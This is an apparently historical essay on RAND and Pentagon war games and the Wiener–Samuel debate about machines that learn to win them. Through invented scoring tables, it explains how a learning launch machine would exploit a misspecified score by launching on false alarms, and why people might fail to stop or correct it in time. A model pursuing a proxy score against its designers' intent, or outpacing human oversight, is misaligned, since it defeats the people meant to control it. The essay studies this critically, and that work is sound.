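RAND's social scientists thought the whole design was ridiculous. Hans Speier, Herbert Goldhamer and two colleagues made their own game and played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Three senior diplomats joined the last round, which lasted all of April. Teams represented the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe, and players could consult several RAND specialists, including Kahn.

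A move in this game was a written, dated government decision, which a team gave to the referees in secret. The referees could ask for the reasons behind it, so the notes and written moves recorded some of the players' reasoning as well as their actions. The referees could also reject anything a real government could not have done, or leak a move to the other side, accurately or not. Another group played "Nature" and supplied events that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people.

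None of the four rounds led to nuclear war. W. P. Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility". People who had called for bold policies in print and criticised Western leaders as timid were just as cautious when they had to decide.

### Why did only one game go nuclear?

Emery attributes the difference to realism. The social scientists' players imagined the consequences vividly enough to feel them, which engaged their moral intuitions even though they never talked about ethics. The mathematicians' players knew the losses in advance as percentages, which made it easier to treat a hydrogen bomb as one more move.

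This is plausible but hard to establish from two games that differed in so many ways. One game had fixed rules and the other had referees. Players could see each other's boards in one but moved in secret in the other. The mathematicians wanted a repeatable test, while Goldhamer wanted a slow game with a lot of discussion. Emery himself says it is not certain why the first group used nuclear weapons so freely. They may have lost interest or been trying to see what the rules allowed. Recordings of the game exist, but RAND had no machine that could play them.

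Emery also considers whether self-interest could explain the restraint, since nuclear war would have been a disaster for every side. He accepts that this is at least as plausible as an ethical motive, but argues that it can't explain why the games turned out differently, because self-interest should have restrained both groups.

If the first two lines of the table of losses covered ordinary attacks, however, a country that struck first did 50 per cent damage to its enemy's capital, while the enemy's reply did only 30 per cent and killed half as many people. A self-interested player who studied those rules had a good reason to attack early, whatever he felt about the real bomb. In that case, the mathematicians' game went nuclear partly because its designers had rewarded striking first.

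The social scientists' result also depended partly on their assumptions. The Soviet team, made up of an American diplomat and two RAND analysts, had to act as its members thought Moscow would. Their "peaceful" policy, which divided the NATO allies, therefore reflected an expert American opinion of Soviet behaviour. If Moscow's real intentions had been different, the game would not have revealed it.

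A larger group of games, which Emery takes from research by Reid Pauly, provides better evidence of restraint. Lincoln Bloomfield, a former State Department official, had adopted the social scientists' method at MIT. Pauly examined 26 political-military games played between 1958 and 1972 and found that players used nuclear weapons in only two. Diplomats, officers and strategists were more reluctant to use them than other players. They rarely said that using the weapons would be immoral, and talked more about deterrence, practical difficulties and their country's reputation. Even so, about 65 per cent of the 77 participants in one survey described their emotional involvement as extreme or intense.

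Players also brought in habits from outside the games. A participant in early crisis games told WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, about a strong tradition that American and Soviet troops should never shoot at each other, because that would mean war. The team playing the Soviets was more willing to send East German troops against the Americans than Soviet troops.

Military planners sometimes had trouble getting a nuclear war started even in a game. "The players generally must be ordered to commence firing", according to a review of Paul Bracken's *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* in The New York Review of Books. The reviewer's explanation was that officers focused on how to fight a nuclear war and had little to say about why one would begin. He names no games and gives no figures, so his account is weaker evidence than Pauly's count.

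This reluctance is reassuring about people, but it makes the games poor training for a launch machine. If players fire because the director tells them to, the record shows a launch but no reason for it. A machine could learn from what happened next, but not when to launch. The political games have the opposite gap, since most of them ended without a nuclear exchange. Even if a machine could learn from both kinds of game, the records would include no decision that led from the crisis in one to the war in the other.

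### The Pentagon's games and TEMPER

By the mid-1960s war gaming was a regular part of military planning. The U.S. Naval Institute article lists separate gaming offices in the Navy, Air Force, Army and Marine Corps, which used games to evaluate proposed weapons, strategy, tactics, supply and intelligence. The Joint War Games Agency served the whole Defense Department.

RAND went on studying crises with human players. One memorandum describes games about three very intense crises in Europe, set between 1966 and 1969. Players could escalate to a limited war with conventional or tactical nuclear weapons, or to general war if they thought their national objectives justified it. The researchers wanted to learn how people make decisions in a crisis and what forces they might need, so they left this choice to the players.

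TEMPER (Technological, Economic, Military and Political Evaluation Routine) was a more ambitious attempt to put world politics into a computer. It simulated the Cold War across the globe. According to Raytheon's *TEMPER Volume II The Theory of the Model* (1965), the company paid for the early work itself, under Clark Abt, and then continued it on a government contract for the Joint War Games Agency. The documentation included instructions for turning the program into games with human players. A separate volume covered the data, which described the world of 1960 in both raw and "adjusted" figures.

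TEMPER represented political behaviour in equations, so somebody had to decide how a government's fears or ambitions would affect its actions. The agency sought outside advice on whether those decisions were sound. In *TEMPER as a Model of International Relations*, Pool, White and colleagues (1966) examined how far research had validated the model's main assumptions and whether they were relevant to managing a crisis. They also reviewed the equations and computer routines that represented politics. Such a review was sensible before relying on the model, but a machine trained inside it could not have done one, because it would have had no other information about politics to check the equations against.

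### What somebody had to supply

During the Second World War, analysts could check this kind of assumption against combat. In 1941, according to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, British aircraft were damaging few German submarines. The crews set their depth charges to explode at 100 feet, assuming that a submarine would see the aircraft two minutes before the attack and dive that far. The physicist Patrick Blackett and his colleagues found from combat records that this was right on average, but a submarine at 100 feet was out of sight and the aircraft would almost certainly miss it. The submarines that crews could still locate had usually started diving late and were only around 25 feet down. After the crews set the charges to 25 feet, the results improved so much that captured Germans thought the British had a new explosive.

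There was no nuclear war to correct the assumptions in the later games in this way. The social scientists at RAND saw that their mathematical colleagues' games still relied on judgement, but that it was now built into the numbers, where players were less likely to notice it.

The damage from a bomb was one such number. Adams describes a model that calculated blast and radioactive fallout but not fire. It treated an air-defence site as destroyed if it lay within a set distance of the explosion, and otherwise as undamaged by the blast. In American Heritage's account, RAND's secret study of the hydrogen bomb in 1951 and 1952 used circles for blast, heat and immediate radiation, and did not mention fallout. The study also assumed that people in cities would have shelters like those of the Second World War. On that basis, 55 twenty-megaton bombs would destroy the fifty largest Soviet cities and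 kill 35 million people.

A learning machine would learn the errors that designers introduce when they leave an effect out of a war game. If they omit fire, for example, their own cities seem safer than they are, but their weapons also seem weaker, so a planner may conclude that he needs more of them.

The Air Battle Model also required estimates of how equipment would perform, including how often bombers would turn back with mechanical faults, how far bombs would miss, how well radar would guide fighters, and how likely a bomb aboard a falling aircraft was to explode. Peacetime tests could help with some of these estimates, but nobody had tested the equipment during a nuclear attack.

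Communications were harder still. The computer could report which targets had been bombed, but none of the five routines Adams describes dealt with a headquarters that lost contact with its forces. Years later, the Carter administration held an exercise simulating a Soviet attack on American command and communications. According to The New York Review of Books, the result was chaos, with the president out of touch with his forces and left to choose between all-out war and doing nothing. Before that exercise, a planner who assumed that orders would always get through might have thought a carefully limited reply was feasible.

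The designers also had to decide what the enemy wanted. In the Air Battle Model, Americans wrote the Soviet plan of attack and gave it to the computer with the other inputs. Adams said that the Soviet Union might have no intercontinental missiles in 1960 or might have a hundred, and that analysts should try both. This was a sensible way to handle an unknown number, but it is much harder to choose two extremes for a government's intentions and be confident that the truth lies between them.

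Finally, somebody had to decide when each game would stop. The Air Battle Model ran until a time the analysts had set beforehand, and the Berlin game had four moves. The social scientists' referees ended play when the players agreed, or at their own discretion. No war in these games ended because the survivors had nothing left to fight with or had negotiated a ceasefire. Yet when play stops can determine who seems to have won, and this becomes a serious problem once a machine is trying to maximise a score.

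### Six bombs and two airfields

*Techniques of Systems Analysis* (Kahn and Mann, 1957), a memorandum that grew out of lectures to Air Force audiences, gives a small example of how much can depend on an assumption. In the example, an attacker has spent $100 million on fourteen planes and six bombs and wants to damage two enemy airfields. Each bomb that gets through destroys 40 per cent of what is left of the airfield it hits. The attacker can send the whole force to one airfield or divide it between the two.

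The better plan depends on how much damage is enough. If the attacker needs to destroy 30 per cent of the total target, he should attack one airfield, which gives him a 0.648 chance of success, compared with 0.388 if he divides the force. If he needs to destroy 60 per cent, he has to divide the force, because one airfield is only half the target. His chance of success is then about one in fifty.

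Kahn and Mann chose figures for a lecture, assuming that 30 per cent would prevent the enemy from winning handsomely and that 60 per cent would leave the attacker's own country mostly intact. They doubted that calculation could settle which goal mattered more.

Their figures also allow a test of the assumption about damage. If the attacker divides his force, the chance of landing no bombs on a given airfield is 0.506, one bomb 0.351, two 0.124 and three 0.019. One bomb on the first airfield and two on the second would destroy 40 per cent of the first and 64 per cent of the second, an average of 52 per cent, which is short of the 60 per cent goal.

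If each bomb destroyed half of what was left, instead of 40 per cent, the same three bombs would destroy 50 and 75 per cent, an average of 62.5 per cent, and he would succeed. He would succeed whenever at least one bomb hit each airfield, except when exactly one hit each. The chance of this is 0.494² − 0.351², or about 0.12. Raising the assumed effect of a bomb by ten percentage points makes the larger goal about six times as likely, with the same planes, defences and plan.

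### The gamers' defence

The people who built these games knew much of this. Adams warned that the inputs to his model were "of tenuous validity" and that it could not predict how a war would go. He trusted it only to compare plans under the same assumptions. Losing the whole American base at Thule in one run meant little, but a planner ought to take notice if it was lost in most runs, with different luck and different Soviet plans. Adams also argued, surely rightly, that no analyst could keep thousands of interacting facts in mind without such help.

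When critics complained that the mathematicians' game was unrealistic, Helmer replied that he had not sought or claimed detailed realism. He saw games as a substitute for experiments that nobody could carry out, such as dropping bombs on armies and factories. The social scientists claimed even less for theirs. Goldhamer wanted players to discuss the problems that came up and did not present the game as a quick way to test strategies. A later thesis, *Beyond the Black Box*, treats war games as "synthetic history", which people should interpret as historians do.

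Kahn and Mann thought analysis was most useful where experience was lacking. In the Second World War much of the equipment was new, and almost any honest and competent analyst could find out something useful about it. But planning for weapons and enemies ten or fifteen years ahead was much harder, and they admitted that competent and honest people "often don't do very well" at it.

They called one common mistake "Modelism", and illustrated it with a mistake of their own. In their model, bombers passed first through defences spread over a wide area and then through defences around the target, with a safe space in between. They calculated that the attacker could do better by waiting until his planes reached this space, counting the survivors and only then assigning targets. But the gain depended on the safe space, which existed only in the model. Real planes that tried to regroup would have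 spent longer under fire, and more of them would have been shot down.

The analysts caught this error because they knew what the model was supposed to represent. A learning machine that found the same trick would have kept using it, since it worked every time. RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) similarly advised analysts that the question was important and the model was not. This advice is a good defence of games as aids to human thought, but it does not help a machine whose only experience is the game, because the machine has no separate knowledge of the question.

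### Why self-play would not help

Samuel's program became a decent checkers player by playing against a copy of itself. Could a launch machine have learned the same way? Computers could have supplied more games than people could. The human games took days or weeks, and Pauly's 26 games covered fourteen years.

A checkers program can learn by playing a copy of itself because the rules are the whole game, and a move that beats the copy works for the same reason against a person. In a simulated nuclear war, the rules are somebody's guesses about what would happen. Two copies of a program could fight a million such wars and learn a great deal about what follows from those guesses, but not whether the guesses are right.

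In their airfield example, Kahn and Mann simulated one attack four times, drawing random numbers by hand, and it destroyed an average of 23 per cent of the target. The full calculation gave 29 per cent. They put the probable error of the four trials at five percentage points. Errors of this kind shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so 400 trials would reduce it to half a point, and 40,000 to a twentieth of a point.

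But all those trials would converge on 29 per cent, which is right only if a bomb destroys 40 per cent of an airfield. If a real bomb destroyed half, no number of trials would reveal the mistake, because the computer would use 40 per cent to calculate each result. Error in the simulated average comes both from having too few trials and from having the wrong model. More trials reduce only the first kind of error, and may make people more confident in a wrong answer.

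Self-play could still have been useful, because it might expose consequences of the rules that the designers had missed, such as the advantage the mathematicians' table gave to whoever struck first. A designer who saw this could ask whether he believed it and perhaps change the table. But the designer would have to make that correction, and the program would keep striking first until he did.

A better reply is that the machine could train on many sets of assumptions instead of one. Adams recommended that human planners do something similar, raising and lowering one estimate at a time to see whether the result changed. He reused the same random numbers so that chance could not explain a different result. If a plan did well whether a bomb destroyed 30 or 60 per cent of an airfield, the exact figure would matter less. Training across such a range would probably have produced a safer machine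 than training on a single best estimate.

Somebody would still have to choose the range and decide how often each value should come up. A machine that faced a hundred Soviet missiles in most games would learn a different policy from one that usually faced none, and American estimates of Soviet strength around 1960 were badly wrong. Varying the estimates also would not add anything the designers never thought to include. The Air Battle Model did not simulate fires in cities, so running it with every combination of bomb size, radar quality and weather would still have left them out.

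## What would a machine trained to win a war game do?

Wiener thought a machine trained to win a war game might win it in a way that would destroy its own country if the game's scoring was wrong. In 1960 he called this "a nominal victory on points". Four years later he told U.S. News & World Report that people could make a computer that would "win the war technically and destroy everything."

A machine could learn a disastrous policy if its designers scored the game's results the wrong way, even if they knew exactly what every bomb would do and how the enemy would respond.

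### The Monkey's Paw

Wiener illustrated the point with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A sergeant-major back from India shows an English family a dried paw that grants wishes, and the father wishes for £200. A man from the factory where the son works then tells the parents that their son has died in an accident there. The company accepts no responsibility but offers them £200. They wish their son back, but when a ghost knocks at the door that night, they use their last wish to send it away.

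Wiener wrote in *God and Golem* that this kind of magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected automation to be just as literal, especially when the machines could learn. A machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless its programmers had explicitly included survival in the definition of victory.

In Jacobs's story a holy man had enchanted the paw to teach people not to defy fate, so the harm was deliberate. A machine could do similar harm without malice, because it compares plans only by their scores. Suppose one plan destroys 60 enemy targets and leaves 5 million of the country's own people dead, while another destroys 61 and leaves 50 million dead. A machine scored only on targets destroyed will choose the second. An officer with the same instructions would probably object, because he knows what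 the war is for.

A score can leave things out without leading to disaster. In checkers, a player who wins has no reason to mind how many pieces he lost. In a war game, the plan that destroyed the most targets might also save the most people. Wiener thought a bad result "more than likely" if the score was wrong, but he did not work through an example. An invented one shows how a score that seems sensible could lead to a bad result.

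### Launching on a false alarm

Suppose the machine gains a point for each enemy target destroyed and loses a point for each target its own side loses. A warning arrives, and the machine must launch or wait. If it launches, it destroys 90 targets and the enemy destroys 60 in reply, whether or not the enemy was planning to attack. If it waits and the warning is true, its side loses 70 targets and it destroys 40 with the weapons it has left. If it waits and the warning is false, nothing happens.

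| Choice | Warning is true | Warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 90 − 60 = +30 | 90 − 60 = +30 |
| Wait | 40 − 70 = −30 | 0 |

Launching scores higher in both columns, so the better choice doesn't depend on how reliable the warning is. If one alarm in ten were true, waiting would average −3 points and launching would average +30. After enough games, a machine that changed its policy to improve its results would launch on every alarm, true or false. It would also launch without an alarm if the rules allowed it, because a false alarm differs from no alarm only in the signal.

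If the alarm is false, the machine gains 30 points by launching, but its country loses 60 targets it could have kept by doing nothing.

The score produces this result because it counts each enemy loss as a gain. If the enemy used the same method, its score would always be the opposite of the machine's, −30 whenever the machine scored +30. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game. In such a game peace can never be better than war for both sides, because any points one side loses in a war go to the other. Yet in the example one country loses 60 targets and the other loses 90, and both would be better off without the war.

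Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical biologist who wrote widely on game theory, thought strategists had made this mistake about the Cold War. According to a 1970 review of his books in The New York Review of Books, he argued that they had treated international relations as a zero-sum game instead of a different kind of game. The reviewer conceded that an all-out war for survival might be something like a zero-sum game, but called it a travesty to describe peacetime relations that way.

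Estimates from the period show that subtracting one side's losses from the other's can mislead. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Summary of Population Fatalities from Nuclear War in 1966* (1962) included preliminary figures for a Soviet first strike on military and urban-industrial targets. Without warning, the war would kill 75 million Americans, 115 million West Europeans and 65 million Soviet citizens. With fifteen minutes' warning, the Soviet figure rose to 75 million and the other two stayed the same. If the score were Soviet deaths minus American deaths, in millions, the warning would improve it from −10 to 0 without saving anyone. The West European deaths would not affect the score.

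The designers could count only their own side's losses instead. Launching would then score −60, and waiting would score −70 if the warning was true and 0 if it was false. Waiting would be better unless the warning had more than a 60/70, or about 86 per cent, chance of being true. This scoring rule is a clear improvement, but people who wanted the machine for deterrence would probably reject it. Once an attack was over, retaliating would save none of the country's own targets, so it would not improve the machine's score.

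### Adding survival to the score

The obvious reply to Wiener is to add survival to the original score, an exception he himself allowed for. Suppose the designers subtract a penalty, *P*, whenever their own side loses more than 50 targets. Their side always loses 60 targets if it launches, so launching now scores 30 − *P*. Waiting scores −30 − *P* if the warning is true and still scores 0 if it is false.

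Let *p* be the chance that the warning is true. Waiting then scores −*p*(30 + *P*) on average. This is better than launching when

−*p*(30 + *P*) > 30 − *P*, or *p* < (*P* − 30)/(*P* + 30).

With a penalty below 30, the machine still launches every time. With a penalty of 100, it waits if the chance that the warning is true is below 70/130, or 54 per cent. With a penalty of 1,000, the threshold is 970/1,030, or 94 per cent. To raise the threshold to 99 per cent, the designers would need a penalty of 5,970.

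The reply therefore works in part. For an alarm with a 5 per cent chance of being true, a penalty of 34 would be enough to make the machine wait. Convincing alarms, such as the simulated attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979, are harder to handle. If the machine estimated a 60 per cent chance of a real attack, it would launch with a penalty of 100 and wait with a penalty of 1,000. Whoever sets the penalty has to do so without a measured probability of a real attack.

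A machine that learned from war games would estimate from them how likely a warning is to be true. The games' designers want to practise fighting a war, so they may well stage more real attacks than false alarms. If nine warnings in ten were true in the games, a machine with a penalty of 100 would learn to launch on a warning. It would then do the same in service, where nearly every warning might be false.

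Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, studied a very similar choice from the Soviet side. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, compared the value to the Soviet Union of striking first, being struck first and having no all-out war. He defined the "critical risk" as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would find striking and waiting equally attractive:

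critical risk = (no war − striking first)/(no war − being struck first).

With the machine's scores of 0 for no war, 30 − *P* for striking first and −30 − *P* for being struck first, this formula again gives (*P* − 30)/(*P* + 30). Ellsberg wanted the Soviet critical risk to be high because, if it was low, a Soviet attack could seem rational even in response to the ambiguous signals that any warning system occasionally produces.

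He also showed that human planners could be misled by a narrow score. If they judged new weapons only by how much worse they made the result of a surprise attack for the Soviet Union, putting unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe would seem slightly useful. But the missiles would add much more to an American first strike than to retaliation, because a Soviet surprise attack could destroy most of them. Soviet leaders would therefore have more to fear from waiting and would need less evidence of an American attack before deciding to strike. By a measure that included this effect, the missiles might make the United States less safe.

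The unmeasured probability causes a further difficulty. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described how many people, when the likelihoods are very unclear, act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest. In this example, such caution favours launching, because launching scores the same whether the warning is true or false, while waiting through a real attack gives the lowest score of all. With a penalty of 100, someone who put the chance of a real attack at 50 per cent ought to wait, but he would launch if he acted as though it were 60 per cent.

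The penalty also makes losing 51 targets far worse than losing 50. Once the machine predicts that it will lose more than 50, it has little reason to protect the rest, since each counts for only one point. A penalty that grew with every loss would be better, but the designers would then have to choose a series of numbers instead of one.

### The Pentagon's own measures

McNamara's Pentagon used numbers like these to decide how many nuclear weapons it needed. His best-known standard was "assured destruction", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after it had struck first. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, later said officials had decided that the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and 50 per cent of Soviet industry would be enough. They called this a "judgment" by McNamara that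 the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

Enthoven's office estimated that 100 warheads of one megaton each would kill about 37 million people, 15 per cent of the population, and destroy 59 per cent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 per cent of the population and destroy 72 per cent of industry. Each further increase in destruction would cost much more, which gave McNamara a reason to stop buying weapons.

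The same standard would be an appalling way to score a machine fighting a war. The first 100 warheads would meet the target for industry but not the one for population, so the machine could raise its score by sending 100 more, which on these figures would kill about 15 million more people. McNamara wanted the United States to be able to do this damage so that nobody would attack it. If the designers gave the machine points for doing the damage, it would learn to do it whether or not there was anyone left to deter.

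Assured destruction also allowed for enormous American losses. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said the United States must be able to absorb the full weight of an attack on its forces, industry, cities and people and still destroy the attacker's society. A force could meet this standard even if few of the people it was meant to protect survived.

McNamara took those people into account. The memorandum *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* (1966) set a separate aim, "Damage Limitation", which meant reducing harm to the American population and industry if deterrence failed. Officials had therefore already added survival to their measures, which is the obvious reply to Wiener. They still had to decide how much to spend on each aim. According to *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, McNamara worried that damage limitation depended heavily on the Soviet response, which was very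 uncertain. In the invented example, that response is represented by the 60 targets lost after launching, a number the designers simply assumed.

A Joint Staff review from June 1964 shows that the nuclear war plan required 95 per cent damage to the top-priority nuclear targets, according to the National Security Archive (2018), which calls this "overkill". Suppose each bomb destroys 70 per cent of what is left of a target. Two bombs would then destroy 91 per cent and three about 97 per cent, so raising the requirement from 90 to 95 per cent would mean a third bomb for every such target. If a machine were scored only on damage, where the fallout went would not affect its score.

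### Can anyone put a number on such a loss?

Analysing a game mathematically requires giving every outcome a numerical value, even when the gains and losses are things like loyalty or prestige. The reviewer of Rapoport's books warned that people may forget how rough these values are because the results look exact. A designer might be unsure whether to set the penalty in the example at 100 or 1,000, but if he chose 100, the machine would still act on an exact threshold of 53.8 per cent.

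Rapoport objected to more than the rough numbers. He wrote that game theory had "insuperable limitations" as a guide to rational decisions in a conflict. According to the reviewer, he also thought that rationality that ignored human feeling about killing people was fatally flawed. But he did not want to abandon the theory. In *The Use and Misuse of Game Theory* (Scientific American, December 1962), he argued that it could not solve human conflicts but could teach people what they had to do to solve them rationally. Oskar Morgenstern, who had developed game theory with von Neumann, also objected to its use in strategy, according to Zagare's *Explaining the Long Peace* (2017).

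Ellsberg complained that policy-makers dismissed such models as too simple and then made decisions using much cruder assumptions that they had never written down. A president deciding whether to launch on a doubtful warning has to weigh the risk of starting a war by mistake against the harm from waiting, even if he never puts a number on either.

But Ellsberg also wrote that his model was "in no sense a machine for providing answers". He thought it could help people ask useful questions and test the answers they were given. Officials using the example could see that a penalty of 100 meant launching at 54 per cent, decide this was absurd, and go back to argue about the penalty. A launch machine would need the penalty to be set before anyone knew what the warning would look like. Rapoport's doubts are much more serious for a launch machine than for Ellsberg's use of game theory.

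### Who gained from low estimates?

Wiener thought the clergy, as well as the armed forces and the missile companies, had a reason to want low estimates of the damage, because a war with no survivors would deprive the clergy of the excitement of a crusade. He wrote that many such people, when preparing a war game for a machine, would "ask for the £200" and forget to say that the son should survive.

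In the example, a low estimate of losses could cancel the penalty. Suppose the designers assume that the enemy's reply would destroy 50 targets instead of 60. Launching then scores 90 − 50 = +40, and the penalty does not apply because losses are not above 50. The machine would launch on every alarm, however large the penalty.

Wiener cited no study or figure showing that anyone had lowered an estimate for these reasons. The motives he described are believable, but they don't all lead to low estimates. A missile company could profit from exaggerating the enemy's strength, since that would be a reason to buy more missiles. McNamara told planners to assume a "worst plausible case" when judging an attacker's capabilities and intentions. The 1962 estimate of 75 million American deaths didn't make nuclear war seem harmless, though it was top secret and Wiener gave no sign of knowing about it.

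Wiener had better grounds for suspecting that the estimates left out important kinds of damage. RAND's hydrogen-bomb study omitted fallout, and the Air Battle Model omitted fire. Analysts may have left these effects out because they were hard to calculate, not because they wanted to make war look better, but a machine trained on their figures would learn the same policy either way.

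## Could people have stopped or corrected the machine in time?

A badly chosen score would be much less dangerous if people could notice its effects and switch the machine off before it launched anything. Wiener doubted they could. Samuel, whose checkers program was Wiener's main evidence, thought that a machine could do only what people had instructed it to, and that people would therefore stay in charge.

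### Too fast to criticise

In 1960 Wiener claimed that machines "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He allowed that people might eventually be able to explain everything a machine did, but he feared that this would take them too long. A machine that works much faster than people, even if it is no cleverer, may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so. By then it is too late for criticism to help. He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to what he sees.

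Samuel unintentionally illustrated this in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a Fortune article by Burck (1964). He said that his program did not beat him by any technique unknown to people. Its memory, accuracy and speed let it make "a detailed but unimaginative analysis" in a few seconds that would take a person years. Samuel meant this to show that the machine was not superior to man. But if checking such an analysis took a working year of 2,000 hours, a president with fifteen minutes could check only one eight-thousandth of it, and it would help him little to know that a person could eventually have done the analysis.

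To stop a machine, people must be able to stop it and know that they should. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia. A patient with this condition may have healthy muscles and motor nerves, but he cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position or whether he is about to fall. Wiener thought this could be as disabling as paralysis. People with a working off switch would be similarly helpless if they did not know that the machine was about to do something disastrous.

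In November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a false attack, and officers took almost six minutes to conclude that it was not real. If a machine had been set to launch ten seconds after the warning, they would have had only those ten seconds to stop it, and no good reason yet to do so. By the time they knew the attack was false, the missiles would have been in flight and nobody could have recalled them.

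People can fail to stop a machine in time even when it runs slowly enough for them to intervene. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum production. He could switch it off at any time, but unsold bottles bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

Designers could make a launch machine wait. A ten-minute pause would have been long enough in 1979. It would fit within a fifteen-minute warning, but not within the three to seven minutes available for missiles from nearby submarines. Wiener's argument therefore shows that the owners would have to give up much of the speed that made the machine attractive, not that people must always be too slow.

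They would also have to decide what happens if nobody responds during the pause. If the machine needs someone's consent to launch, it will do nothing after an attack that kills everyone who could consent, which is one of the cases it was meant to handle. If it launches unless somebody objects, a false alarm could start a war because a broken telephone line kept anyone from objecting.

In *God and Golem*, Wiener pointed out that people usually pursue a goal in stages, comparing their progress with what they expected and turning back if something is wrong. If a machine makes these comparisons itself and nobody can inspect it until it has finished, a catastrophe is much more likely. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric devices unless it had a handle he could use to take over. A war fought with missiles has very few stages at which anyone could take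 over.

### "Nothing comes out which has not been put in"

Samuel's reply to Wiener appeared in Science on 16 September 1960. According to the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He said any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. To believe otherwise, he wrote, one had to believe either in magic or that human will was an illusion and people were as mechanical as machines.

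In these passages Samuel writes about machines in general, not nuclear weapons. His argument works best against Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves. Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have ended up controlling his less intelligent Roman master, and that machines would come closer to dominating people as they improved. Samuel could fairly reply that the Greek slave had wishes of his own, and ask where a machine would get any.

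Other computer scientists held views similar to Samuel's. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, told U.S. News & World Report that a computer, like a knife, could be a dangerous weapon in irresponsible hands, but that nobody would think of banning knives. The comparison works for a computer that does calculations for its owner, but less well for a launch machine, because the owner of a knife decides each time whether to use it.

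### Following the program and foreseeing the result

Wiener's warning about launch machines applies even if they have no wishes. He agreed that, in one sense, the designer and programmer had put all of the checkers program's unexpected intelligence into it, but he denied that they must have foreseen all its new habits. He reasoned that if Samuel, its programmer, had foreseen them, Samuel should have had no trouble beating it.

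The disagreement is clearer with the invented launch machine, which gained a point for each enemy target and lost one for each of its own. Its designers specified the score and the method of learning. They never instructed it to launch on false alarms and would have been horrified by the idea, but that policy scored best. Samuel could have called this a subsidiary intention, because it followed from the designers' instructions. He would have been right about where the policy came from, but that would not have helped the designers predict it.

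Samuel and Wiener could therefore agree that the machine does exactly what its program makes it do. To Samuel, this meant that people remained in control, but Wiener thought people could write every instruction and still lose control, because they could not work out the consequences in time.

Samuel's defeat by his own program is a fair test of whether a programmer can foresee what his program will do. Burck reported in October 1964 that the program "now consistently beats him", while Wiener thought Samuel had overtaken it again after some practice. They may have been describing different versions. On either account, Samuel for a time could not foresee the program's moves well enough to win, even though he had written all of it.

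This supports Wiener's point about foresight, but it also supports Samuel's point about purpose, since the program always played to win at checkers, the task Samuel had given it. Samuel's defeat does not by itself show that learning made the program hard to predict, because a program with fixed weights might also have beaten him if it could look far enough ahead. The weights are better evidence, since learning reversed the signs of two leading features, a change Samuel did not choose.

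Samuel thought people would keep up with the machines. He told Burck that as machines improved, their makers would have to understand more, because teaching a machine to be intelligent took "a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding". But his own checkers program makes this doubtful. He understood very well how to make a machine learn, but he was not a very good checkers player. Engineers could likewise understand perfectly how a launch machine learned without knowing when a country should launch its missiles.

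Some of his colleagues were less sure that everything had to come from the programmer. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of artificial intelligence at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, described a very large program that different people had written independently over a long period. It would take in varied information and change itself from experience. They thought its behaviour might become complex enough to produce "effective surprise", their test of creativity. They were thinking of symphonies and novels, but a launch machine would probably also have had many programmers. If each had written a part without knowing the rest, it would be hard to say whose intentions the machine was carrying out.

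Samuel conceded one possible exception, that people might eventually build a machine as complex as the brain, which could act independently of them. He thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night, because so little was known about how the brain's cells are connected. Today's large neural networks have weakened this reassurance. Although they aren't copies of the brain, their makers have trained them to do many difficult things without being able to explain in detail how the networks do them.

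### Checking the machine beforehand

A better defence of Samuel's position is that people could criticise the machine well before a fifteen-minute emergency. They could train it in peacetime, stop it from learning further, and spend years studying its rule before connecting it to a missile. Wiener's argument about speed is much weaker against a machine tested in this way.

How much less depends on how many situations the testers have to consider. Suppose the machine receives 20 yes-or-no reports. They can be combined in 2<sup>20</sup> ways, or about a million. A person who spent a minute judging each combination and worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost nine years. With 30 reports there are about a billion combinations, and the work would take almost 9,000 years.

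Nobody would test the machine so laboriously, because a computer could list the combinations that led to a launch, and people could look for patterns or examine the most worrying cases. They might well notice that the machine launched whenever a single radar reported an attack. But they would have to judge many of the other cases by their own ideas about nuclear war, and a problem nobody had thought of could survive years of testing. Samuel's confidence is most justified for a small machine with a rule that people can read, but such a machine would lack much of the flexible judgement that made learning attractive.

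### Did Samuel change his mind?

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He thought some problems that seemed to need human intelligence should "in all justice" go to machines.

Samuel returned to Wiener almost twenty years later, after P. R. Masani, a mathematician at the University of Pittsburgh, sent him an earlier paper of Wiener's to review, on the future of automatic machinery. Samuel (1981) told Masani that he disagreed with Wiener so much that he had found it very hard to write a satisfactory review. He nevertheless called the paper level-headed and contrasted it with Wiener's 1960 article in Science. He wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and had died too soon to see that his fears were "largely unjustified".

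The file that contains the letter also holds what seem to be discarded drafts. In a harsher one, Samuel complained that Wiener's followers did science and civilisation a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings." He also thought recent advances in computing would have greatly increased Wiener's obsession. In what appears to be the final version, he wrote only that one could speculate about what Wiener would say.

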